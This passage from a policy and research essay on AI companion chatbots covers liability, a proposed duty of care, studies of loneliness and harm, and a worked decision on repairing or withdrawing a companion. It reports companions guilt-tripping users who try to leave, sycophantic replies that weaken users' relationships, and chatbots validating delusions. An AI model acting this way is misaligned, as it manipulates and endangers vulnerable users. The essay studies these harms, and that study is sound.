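*200 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 7%*

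All 3,000 people could sue and lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 200 extra crises. With only statistics as evidence, nobody could win unless the companion had at least doubled the number of crises.

Chat logs can help some plaintiffs prove causation. Lawyers in a drug case seldom have a record of how the drug affected one patient's thinking, but an AI companion's logs may show a user becoming more isolated week by week and explaining why. Logs can also mislead a jury, which may find the company liable because of an appalling reply even though the reply made no difference to what the user did. Suicide cases are harder to win because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though they recognize exceptions.

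Settlements usually keep the evidence private. Character.AI settled five cases, including Garcia's, and the public doesn't know what the families received or what evidence from the company's internal records would have come out at trial. A family may have good reasons to accept such terms, including speed and privacy. But companies are supposed to learn from liability what harm costs, and they can't learn that from a rival's settlement if the amount is secret. Researchers also lose evidence about which designs are dangerous. Florida has a law against court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard, and other states could copy it.

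### A statutory duty of care

Some advocates would keep liability but have a law define in advance what companies owe their users. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers. These companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when they design, build and run a chatbot, test for such harm, and publish the results. Injured people would have a clear route to court.

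The group mainly argues that companies can abandon voluntary commitments once these get in the way of growth. It cites as an example the general safety promises that large AI companies made to the White House in 2023, and says the companies have kept only half of them.

Two senators introduced a related bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let both governments and injured people sue. That would settle one of the questions the *Garcia* case left open.

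The duty of care would fix several problems with ordinary lawsuits. A regulator with the legal power to enforce it could act on a missing test or a known fault without waiting for a death or proving what caused one. Published results would give other companies, parents and researchers some of the information that settlements hide.

The duty is less certain to catch faults before launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that under such a law OpenAI could likely have found the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before releasing it. But OpenAI already tests its models extensively, and required tests would help only if they resembled the ones that outsiders used to find those failures. Courts would still have to decide which precautions are reasonable, so they would again have to weigh the quantities in Hand's formula. The proposal protects only minors, so an adult harmed by a companion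 would still depend on ordinary negligence and product law.

For a case like Character.AI's, the most useful feature of the duty of care is that it would apply to whoever runs the chatbot. A buyer can acquire an app without taking on the previous owner's debts, but the buyer would owe the duty of care from the day it started running the app.

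## What studies show about harm and benefit

A company, regulator or court deciding what happens to an AI companion has to estimate how it affects its users. Study findings are fairly consistent for typical adults, but there is hardly any evidence about the few who may be badly harmed. A conversation with a companion tends to improve a person's mood for a while. Over several weeks, companions have little effect on loneliness. Over a year, heavier use is associated with slightly lower well-being, though nobody has shown that the use causes it.

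### Trials lasting several weeks

The best evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign people to groups by chance. The groups should therefore start out alike, so any later difference probably comes from what the researchers asked each group to do. This avoids the problem that lonely people may be more likely to seek out AI companions.

In four trials, people were asked to chat with an AI for two to four weeks. In one, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students talked to a chatbot that researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had people use Replika. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI, compared different ways of using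 ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one model whose replies were aimed more or less strongly at befriending people.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI.

Some of the results below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If 100 people stood in order of loneliness, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle about four places toward the least lonely end.

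| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result for loneliness or social life | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 first-semester students, two weeks | Texting a fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | Chatbot no better than the journal; only texting a student reduced loneliness | Students only |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults (155 analyzed), 21 days | Word games | No significant difference | Too small to detect a modest effect |
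| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Other topics, and text or voice | No significant difference between assigned groups | No group without AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | Colder versions of the same model | 0.04 standard deviations, too small to tell from zero | No randomized group without AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, 14 days without AI | One day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower without AI | Few used AI for company, and all knew which group they were in |

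Chatting with an AI did not reduce loneliness more than the alternative did in any of the first four trials. Texting another student reduced loneliness by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. But the students had briefly met their partners face to face first, which may have helped.

Four weeks after the trial with word games ended, 62% of the people who had played the games said they had carried on, compared with 22% of those who had used Replika. This is reassuring, since most of the Replika users didn't find the companion hard to give up. The trial is much weaker evidence that companions have no effect on loneliness, because by a rough calculation, a trial with 155 people will usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. That is roughly three times the effect Zhao and colleagues found.

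In the trial by Fang and colleagues, everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and some people used it for much longer. Those people ended up slightly lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. Because participants chose how long to talk, this part of the trial, like an ordinary survey, can't show whether longer use caused these differences. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial, but as Guingrich and Graziano point out, it might have fallen anyway.

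The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the most surprising, because its participants mostly weren't looking for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Those who gave up AI were still less lonely two weeks after they could use it again, but their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change.

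This suggests that AI can replace some human contact even when it doesn't imitate a friend. It doesn't show how users of AI companions would react, because everyone in the experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The most attached users would probably refuse that offer.

### Relief that doesn't build up

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion, partly because it measured how lonely people felt before and after a conversation. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation, but the benefit did not grow from one session to the next. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), calls the benefit acute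 rather than durable.

So the favorable and unfavorable results can both be right, because someone can feel less alone after a good conversation and still be as lonely as ever at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in mood. The warmer versions of their model left people feeling about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than the colder ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. Gill's comparison of companions to painkillers fits these results.

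Two trials of chatbots built for a particular purpose have found longer-lasting benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial with a recruitment target of 220 adults who had been through a breakup. One group had a single session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about the breakup, while the other only filled in questionnaires. The paper reports a sustained reduction in distress, with the main measurement taken a week after the session. De Freitas also describes a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those not given the app.

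These results are encouraging, but in both trials the comparison group got nothing in place of the chatbot. People often report feeling better when researchers give them something that is supposed to help. A fairer test would give the comparison group a self-help booklet or a call with a volunteer. The results also provide little evidence about Replika or Character.AI, because a tool that helps someone through a breakup in one session doesn't need to be designed to bring them back every night.

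### Attachment without lasting benefit

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of how attachment develops. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, to produce five versions in steps from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

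At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people felt less understood by the model but became sadder when conversations ended, particularly if they had a warmer version. The researchers described this as wanting the model more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

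About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one extra person will develop it. If the conversations are also about personal matters, the estimate is one in every 11. The researchers sorted every participant into one of four groups according to how their ratings changed, so a fairly small shift was apparently enough to place someone in this one. Nobody diagnosed these people with a dependence, and most of them may have been able to stop without trouble.

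Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. This is not very reassuring, because in tests of 100 commercial and open models, newer ones tended to be warmer. The typical model released in 2025 was only a little cooler than the version that produced the most attachment.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either their emotions or British politics. After a month, the first group's emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the second's. But the emotional conversations may not have done damage. People who discussed their emotions were no worse off than people in a separate study who talked to the model only once, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Talking to a chatbot about your feelings every day may mostly take up time you could have spent on something more useful.

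### How a companion might cause harm

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, map possible ways a companion's design could harm people. One begins with the lack of a natural end to a relationship with software. Another begins with a companion that seems anxious about being abandoned, which could make its user feel guilty or protective. Knox and colleagues describe most of these routes as hypotheses that others should test.

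The paper defines harm by comparing a user with two imaginary versions of the same person, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. A user who is worse off than either has been harmed. The formula for excess harm uses only the first comparison. Under the second, a companion that makes someone less lonely could still harm them, because the company could have offered the same comfort without the companion pleading with them to stay.

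Experiments support parts of some of these routes. De Freitas reports an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. Some bots made users feel guilty for leaving, and one wrote that it had grabbed the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the general public, these tactics kept people talking longer. They are therefore good candidates for removal, even though nobody has measured whether the extra time makes users lonelier.

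Sycophantic AI could harm people by damaging their relationships with others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people talked to an AI model about a conflict they had with someone else. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a more honest one. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain why people were less willing to repair the conflict. The experiment measured people's intentions, so we don't know how many relationships suffered.

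An AI companion may also change where people turn for help. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them a partner. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also analyzed a 28-day study of 981 people, carried out with OpenAI. Daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

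A month is too short to show whether a small shift like this is harmful. Over several years, it could leave someone with few people to call. It could also do no harm, if people take minor worries to a chatbot and save the serious ones for their friends.

### Users followed for a year

None of the longer studies assigned people to use or avoid an AI companion. The most relevant, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

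When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the steps together, heavier use at the start was associated, through continued use, with well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The first survey did not ask how much time people spent with others, so the researchers measured in-person contact and final well-being at the same time. Chatbots may have drawn people away from their friends, but the results would look the same if people who became depressed during the year stopped going out and started using chatbots more.

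Only 37% of the original users answered the second survey. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original group no longer used the website through which the researchers had recruited them. But the heaviest users and the happiest users were also less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to someone who became very ill and stopped answering surveys.

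Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Social chatbot use did not clearly predict later scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure later turned to chatbots more. The researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

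*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* matched Reddit users who had started using AI companions with similar users who had not, and compared how each group's posts changed. Companion users later wrote more about other people and expressed more grief. They also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching can account for what people had already posted, but not for events they never mentioned, such as a divorce or a death, that led them to start using a companion.

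Together, these studies suggest it is more likely that lonely people seek out AI companions than that the companions make them lonely. Both can happen to the same person, and a company waiting for surveys like these to separate the two will probably wait a long time.

### What users say about suicidal thoughts

The most important claim of benefit is that AI companions prevent suicides. It comes mainly from Maples and colleagues' survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, about 3%, said the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The same share of Replika's 2.5 million users would be 75,000 people.

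That extrapolation is much too generous. The survey had no comparison group, and most people who think about suicide do not go on to attempt it, so many of the 30 would probably have survived without the app. Users may also credit the companion for help that came from a friend, a therapist or the passage of time. The survey also covered only current users, so it missed anyone who had died or had left because the companion made things worse.

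Dismissing these reports would still be a mistake. The students knew what they had been thinking that night and what they did next, and some of them are probably right. Their accounts have much the same standing as a family's belief that a chatbot contributed to a death, because in both cases the people closest to the event describe it sincerely and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Taking only one kind of account seriously would give a distorted picture.

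### Crisis conversations and chat logs

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each of the first two groups would include about 1.2 million people a week and the third about 560,000, with some overlap. Claypool quotes the 1.2 million figure for suicidal planning or intent.

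These numbers count people in crisis who talk to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused the crisis. About one in twenty adults in the United States has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have many such conversations. The figure for attachment is more directly about the product, but it depends on where OpenAI draws the line between liking a chatbot and relying on it too much.

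The counts show that a small change in the model could affect many people. If an update made things worse for 1% of the people showing signs of suicidal intent, it would affect 12,000 people a week, and no survey would detect it.

*New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes a study of 35,290 excerpts from conversations between the AI companion Replika and 10,149 users. Researchers sorted the harmful behavior they found into six types. Harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances, made up 34%, and 26% involved mistreatment within the relationship, such as control or manipulation. About 7% concerned substance abuse or self-harm. These are shares of the harmful exchanges, so they don't show what fraction of all conversations were harmful.

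Logs are especially useful when a user has become delusional, because they can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a false belief and whether the chatbot kept agreeing as the belief grew. If it did, the company has a defect to fix, whatever else was going on in the user's life. But psychosis often begins in early adulthood in people who have never used a chatbot. Logs from people who became ill also leave out everyone who had similar conversations and stayed well, so they can show how an episode unfolds but not how often chatbots cause one.

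### Which users seem to be at risk

Having few other people to talk to is the clearest warning sign of harm so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that Character.AI users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Iyer describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same study, a survey of 1,131 users. In that version, people with little social support were more likely to use the app for companionship, and those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than those who used it for other things.

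This study measured people at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the app made anyone worse. The people it describes also have the most to lose if a company acts on it carelessly, since someone with no friends nearby may have nobody to replace the companion. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, the more vulnerable participants did not report larger effects on their social lives than the others did. But only 31 of them were in the Replika group, and the trial lasted only three weeks.

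Shi and colleagues found that people rated support from an AI more highly than support from a human only if they had chosen the AI. Most trials assign a chatbot to people who didn't ask for one, so they may underestimate how much it helps people who want one. They may also underestimate the harm, because people who want a companion are more likely to keep using it for years.

How close people feel to a chatbot depends partly on which one they use. According to De Freitas, Replika users feel closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users rank the chatbot below every human relationship. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) grouped 467 people who use AI socially into five types, from those who treat it as a tool to those who have an intimate bond with it. People in the more intimate types felt much more cared for by their AI, but the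 types differed only slightly in general loneliness. A user can therefore sincerely say that a companion meets their needs and still be about as lonely as other users.

Sahandi and Banks found that people could form deep bonds with an AI without believing that it had a mind. A company that looked only for users who think their chatbot is alive would miss many of the most attached ones.

### Why a near-zero average can hide severe harm

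None of these trials rules out the harms described in lawsuits. Suppose a companion makes one user in 1,000 much worse, by two standard deviations, and has no effect on anyone else. The average change is then:

*(1 × 2 + 999 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 0.002 standard deviations*

If an AI product harmed one in 1,000 users, it would harm 1,000 people out of a million. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial would have included about two such people. They could measure average emotional health to within about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect of this harm on the average would be 25 times too small for them to detect.

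Counting crises directly doesn't help much in a trial of this size. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in a study, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of participants. If nobody in a trial of 2,000 people had a crisis, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,000, or 1,500 in a million.

Trials are also safer than ordinary use. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had short, scheduled conversations while researchers monitored their welfare. The people in the lawsuits used chatbots for months, often for hours at a time and with nobody monitoring them. If severe harm occurs only when someone who is already unwell uses a chatbot that way, a month of ten-minute chats would rarely cause it.

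These trials would miss rare, large benefits for the same reason. A companion that stopped one user in 1,000 from attempting suicide would look useless in them. The average results are good evidence that companions are neither doing steady, serious harm to most of their adult users nor curing loneliness, but they provide almost no evidence about rare harms or benefits. They also don't cover children, since the trials in the table studied adults.

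### The study that would settle most

A much better study is possible, but it would need a company's cooperation. The company would recruit adults who had just signed up for an AI companion, so that all participants wanted one and none had become attached yet. It would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get the ordinary product. The second would get a version without the features that researchers suspect of causing harm, such as flattery and pleas not to leave. The third, a smaller group, would wait several months for access and receive information about other kinds of support.

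These groups match the two comparisons that Knox and colleagues use to define harm. Some people in the waiting group would download a rival app, which would make it harder to measure the effect of companions in general. But the company would learn what happens to people when its own product isn't available, which it needs to know before withdrawing it.

Outside researchers would register their plan in advance and measure loneliness, time spent with other people, and whether users could cut down their use when they tried. With users' consent, they could also check hospital records for mental-health crises. They would need to analyze the results for people with few friends separately, and stop the study early if one group was clearly doing worse.

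The study's size depends on how small an effect it has to detect. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the yearly rates of crisis in two groups, a standard formula for the number of people needed in each is:

*n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

If a companion doubled the rate of crises from 0.28% to 0.56%, a study would need about 8,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the earlier example, where a million users have 3,000 crises instead of 2,800, the rate rises only from 0.28% to 0.30%, and each group would need about 1.1 million people.

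A trial with a waiting group could therefore detect a very large increase in crises but not a small one. The comparison between two versions of the product could be far larger, because everyone in it gets a companion and big companies already test updates on large numbers of users. Only a few of these companies have enough users for it, and outside researchers can't run it without a company's cooperation, because the company controls which version each user gets.

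## How much evidence should be enough

Until somebody runs that study, a deployer has to decide on weaker evidence, usually starting with a few reports of serious harm to users. How much more it needs depends on the action it is considering. A company can add a warning on suspicion alone, because a needless warning does users little harm. It should have much more evidence before it takes an AI companion away from a million people.

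### Why a count of deaths can't show causation

Some users of any very popular product will die by suicide, whatever the product does. The world's suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to UN News (2025), and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives ChatGPT more than 1 billion users a week. If those users resemble the rest of the world, the number who die by suicide each year is:

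*1,000,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 89,000*

That is about 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman did similar arithmetic in an interview. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 a week. His estimate doesn't show how many of them had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts.

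The same reasoning applies to a smaller product. CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury* puts the American suicide rate at 14.4 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, if an AI companion had a million American users, about 144 of them would die by suicide each year even if the companion had no effect. Some would have talked to it about their despair, because people use companions for that, and their families would later find the conversations.

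Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides linked to chatbots since March 2023, but stressed that "linked" does not mean "caused". With 89,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT users, 11 deaths can't show that chatbots raise the risk. They can't show that chatbots are safe either, since the count relies on cases that became public. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 890 extra deaths a year, and nobody would notice them among the rest. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, clinicians might expect to see many more cases. That is decent evidence against a large effect, but clinicians could easily miss a small one.

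A rising count of harmful incidents is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect more harm per conversation, more conversations or more reporting. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) estimates that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The real number of harmful conversations was probably much lower in both years, because the failure rates came from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests.

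Databases of AI incidents can also give a misleading picture of harm. Mengesha's team used a program to count victims in one database and got 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries about wider problems, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In a second database, the team found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after it removed duplicates and general stories. An AI-written entry in that database, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, states as fact that the model's replies "directly contributed" to suicides and other harms, though the lawsuits only allege this.

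### From reports to a suspicion

Reports are still useful for deciding where to look. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 accounts of mental-health harm collected by a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four accounts described a suicide. Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025, and OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update that April. But ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, which could explain the timing, and everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection".

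Medical records avoid some of that self-selection. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental-health patients at an American hospital system and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Clinicians recorded 24 of these cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The timing is not strong evidence against GPT-4o, because more than half of the study period fell after its release, when far more people were using chatbots. The total of 28 is probably too low, since a case counted only if a clinician had noted the patient's chatbot use.

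Drug regulators have a formal way of finding suspicious patterns in reports, called disproportionality analysis. It compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix about all the others. Suppose a registry of chatbot complaints held these invented numbers:

| | Reports of a suicidal crisis | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion X | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Other chatbots | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

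The proportional reporting ratio is the share of crisis reports for Companion X divided by the share for the others:

*(80 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 10,000) = 8% ÷ 2% = 4*

A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, is (80 × 9,800) / (920 × 200), or about 4.3. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists a common threshold for a signal: at least three reports, a proportional ratio of 2 or more, and a statistical test suggesting that chance is unlikely to explain the result. Companion X easily meets this threshold.

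The ratio doesn't mean that Companion X's users are four times as likely to have a crisis, because the calculation doesn't include the number of users. A much-publicized lawsuit could create a signal by prompting a burst of crisis reports, and an unrelated problem could hide one. If Companion X overcharged its customers and 3,000 of them complained, crisis reports would fall to 2% of its total and the ratio would drop to 1, even though users would be no safer. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat the method as a first screen, after which clinicians must read the individual reports.

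Even this screen can't be run for companion chatbots, because they have no registry. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines.

### What can show causation

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out the best-known guide to moving from an association to a cause. Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, wrote that the decisive question is whether the harm becomes more or less frequent when the exposure changes. Hill suggested considering nine things:

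- how strong the association is
- whether different studies find it
- whether the exposure is tied to one particular harm
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure brings more harm
- whether a plausible mechanism exists
- whether the explanation fits what else is known
- whether experiments support it
- whether similar exposures cause similar harm.

According to *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, Hill warned that no item on his list could prove causation and that the only essential one was that the cause come before the effect. People still often treat the list as a test to pass. The evidence that AI companions cause harm is fairly strong on mechanism, since experiments have shown that flattery and pleas not to leave change what people do. It is weak on specificity, because suicidal crises have many causes.

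A company can use chat logs to check whether a user's distress came before or after the heavy use, and whether people who talk longer get worse faster. It has to keep its detection software the same throughout. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot. Suppose the software flags 0.15% of users, including 0.05% by mistake. If an update raises the mistakes to 0.08%, the flagged share rises by a fifth even though users are no worse off. Logs end when the user closes the app, so the company needs hospital records or follow-up surveys to learn what happened next.

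A staged rollout, which gives a change to a random group of users first, comes closest to answering Hill's question, though it can miss slow effects. Research on social media has had a similar difficulty. Observational studies have often found worrying associations, while randomized trials have found small or conflicting effects. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, question the habit of favoring the trials by default.

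Better data can greatly change a decision, as it did for weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. The US Food and Drug Administration began investigating these drugs in July 2023 after reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior among patients. Individual trials had too few cases to show whether the drugs raised the risk, so the agency pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients. It also compared about 2.2 million people who had started either one of these drugs or a different diabetes drug. Neither analysis found a higher risk, and FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from their labels. The drugs stayed on sale during the investigation, which took two and a half years. Withdrawing them after the first reports would have deprived patients of a useful treatment without lowering their risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior.

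### The two errors

A deployer can err by withdrawing a product that does more good than harm, or by keeping one that does more harm than good. People harmed by a product that stays in use may be identifiable, and they or their families may sue. It is much harder to identify the people harmed by a withdrawal, such as someone whom an AI companion would have talked out of a suicide attempt. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore withdraw a product too readily, while one that depends on subscriptions may wait too long.

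If a company demands more proof of harm before it stops an AI system, it will stop fewer safe systems but leave more harmful ones running. No standard of evidence prevents both errors, so the company has to compare how much harm each would do. This comparison resembles Hand's formula for negligence, except that the company should make it before anyone is hurt and should count the harm its own precautions cause.

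### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI companion has 1 million users. Without it, 1,000 of them (10 in every 10,000) would have a serious crisis each year. If the companion is harmful, the rate rises to 15 in 10,000, which means 500 extra crises a year, and if it is harmless, the rate stays the same.

Before looking at the latest evidence, the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the companion is harmful. This is its prior. It then gets a result that is six times as likely if the companion is harmful as if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying odds:

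*prior odds = 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25*

*new odds = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%*

The expected excess is 60% of 500, or 300 crises a year. Few kinds of evidence justify a ratio as high as 6. A handful of news reports has a ratio close to 1, since there would be some tragic stories among a million users whether or not the product caused harm. The company also can't multiply by 6 again each time another newspaper covers the same lawsuit.

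Suppose that restriction removes 60% of the excess and repair removes 70%. Withdrawal removes all of it, but the loss of the companion causes a one-time total of 100 crises.

| Action | Expected crises, first year | Expected crises, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 300 | 600 |
| Restrict | 120 | 240 |
| Repair | 90 | 180 |
| Withdraw | 100 | 100 |

Repairing the system is slightly better in the first year. Withdrawing it becomes better after about 13 months, because withdrawal causes a loss only once, while an imperfect repair leaves some harm every year.

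So far the example ignores the comfort that people get from the companion. The company has to decide how to weigh that comfort against crises, because no study can determine it. Suppose 50,000 users get comfort from the companion, and the company decides that 1,000 people losing it for a year is as bad as one crisis. Withdrawal then adds the equivalent of 50 crises a year. If restriction loses 40% of the comfort and repair loses 10%, they add the equivalent of 20 and 5 crises a year. Over two years, repair now totals 190 and withdrawal 200, so repair does the least harm. If the company had decided that one crisis was as bad as 2,000 people losing their comfort for a year, withdrawal would still do the least harm.

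Other assumptions matter as much. These are two-year totals, including lost comfort:

| What changes | Restrict | Repair | Withdraw | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 280 | 190 | 200 | Repair |
| Prior is 10% | 200 | 130 | 200 | Repair |
| Prior is 50% | 383 | 267 | 200 | Withdraw |
| Repair removes only 40% of the excess | 280 | 370 | 200 | Withdraw |
| Repair takes six months, with no limits meanwhile | 280 | 293 | 200 | Withdraw |
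| Notice and support halve the crises from withdrawal | 280 | 190 | 150 | Withdraw |
| Half the users move to an equally harmful rival after withdrawal | 280 | 190 | 450 | Repair |

Leaving the companion unchanged ranks last in every row. The choice between repair and withdrawal is much less certain, because a likelihood ratio of 7 instead of 6 would reverse it. A company in this position should probably spend less time arguing about whether the companion is harmful and more time finding out whether its repair works and where users would go if the companion were withdrawn.

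### What better data are worth

More evidence is worth having only if it could change the decision and is worth more than the harm that happens in the meantime. In the example, the company could give the repair to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves. By the standard sample-size formula, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in crises after about four months.

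Suppose first that after waiting four months, the company would always know whether the companion is harmful. It would then withdraw the companion if it is harmful and restore the original version if it is not.

| Plan | Two-year total, including lost comfort |
|---|---|
| Repair for everyone now, with no study | 190 |
| Change nothing for four months and wait for an outside study | 210 |
| Repair for a random half during a four-month study | 176 |

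Leaving the product unchanged while waiting for evidence is worse than not studying the problem at all. The company's own study looks better, but a real trial would miss the harm a fifth of the time, which brings the total back up to about 190 even if the company sensibly kept the repair whenever the trial found nothing. Over three years the study is the best plan, with a total of about 235 against 250 for immediate withdrawal, the next best. So a company that expects to run a companion for years has good reason to pay for a proper trial, but "we need more research" is a poor excuse for leaving the product unchanged in the meantime.

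### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company that sees the results first can always find a reason why they fall short. It should write down beforehand what it will measure, when it will look and which result will trigger which action. The example gives a set of thresholds for the probability that the companion is harmful, using two-year totals and counting lost comfort:

- above about 1.5%, repair it
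- above about 7%, restrict it if no repair is ready
- above 40%, withdraw it if no repair works
- above about 63%, withdraw it even though a repair is available.

How much evidence justifies withdrawal therefore depends on what else the company could do. Hill would probably have agreed, since he advised weighing costs and benefits when acting on evidence. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* argues that people cite his famous list but overlook this advice.

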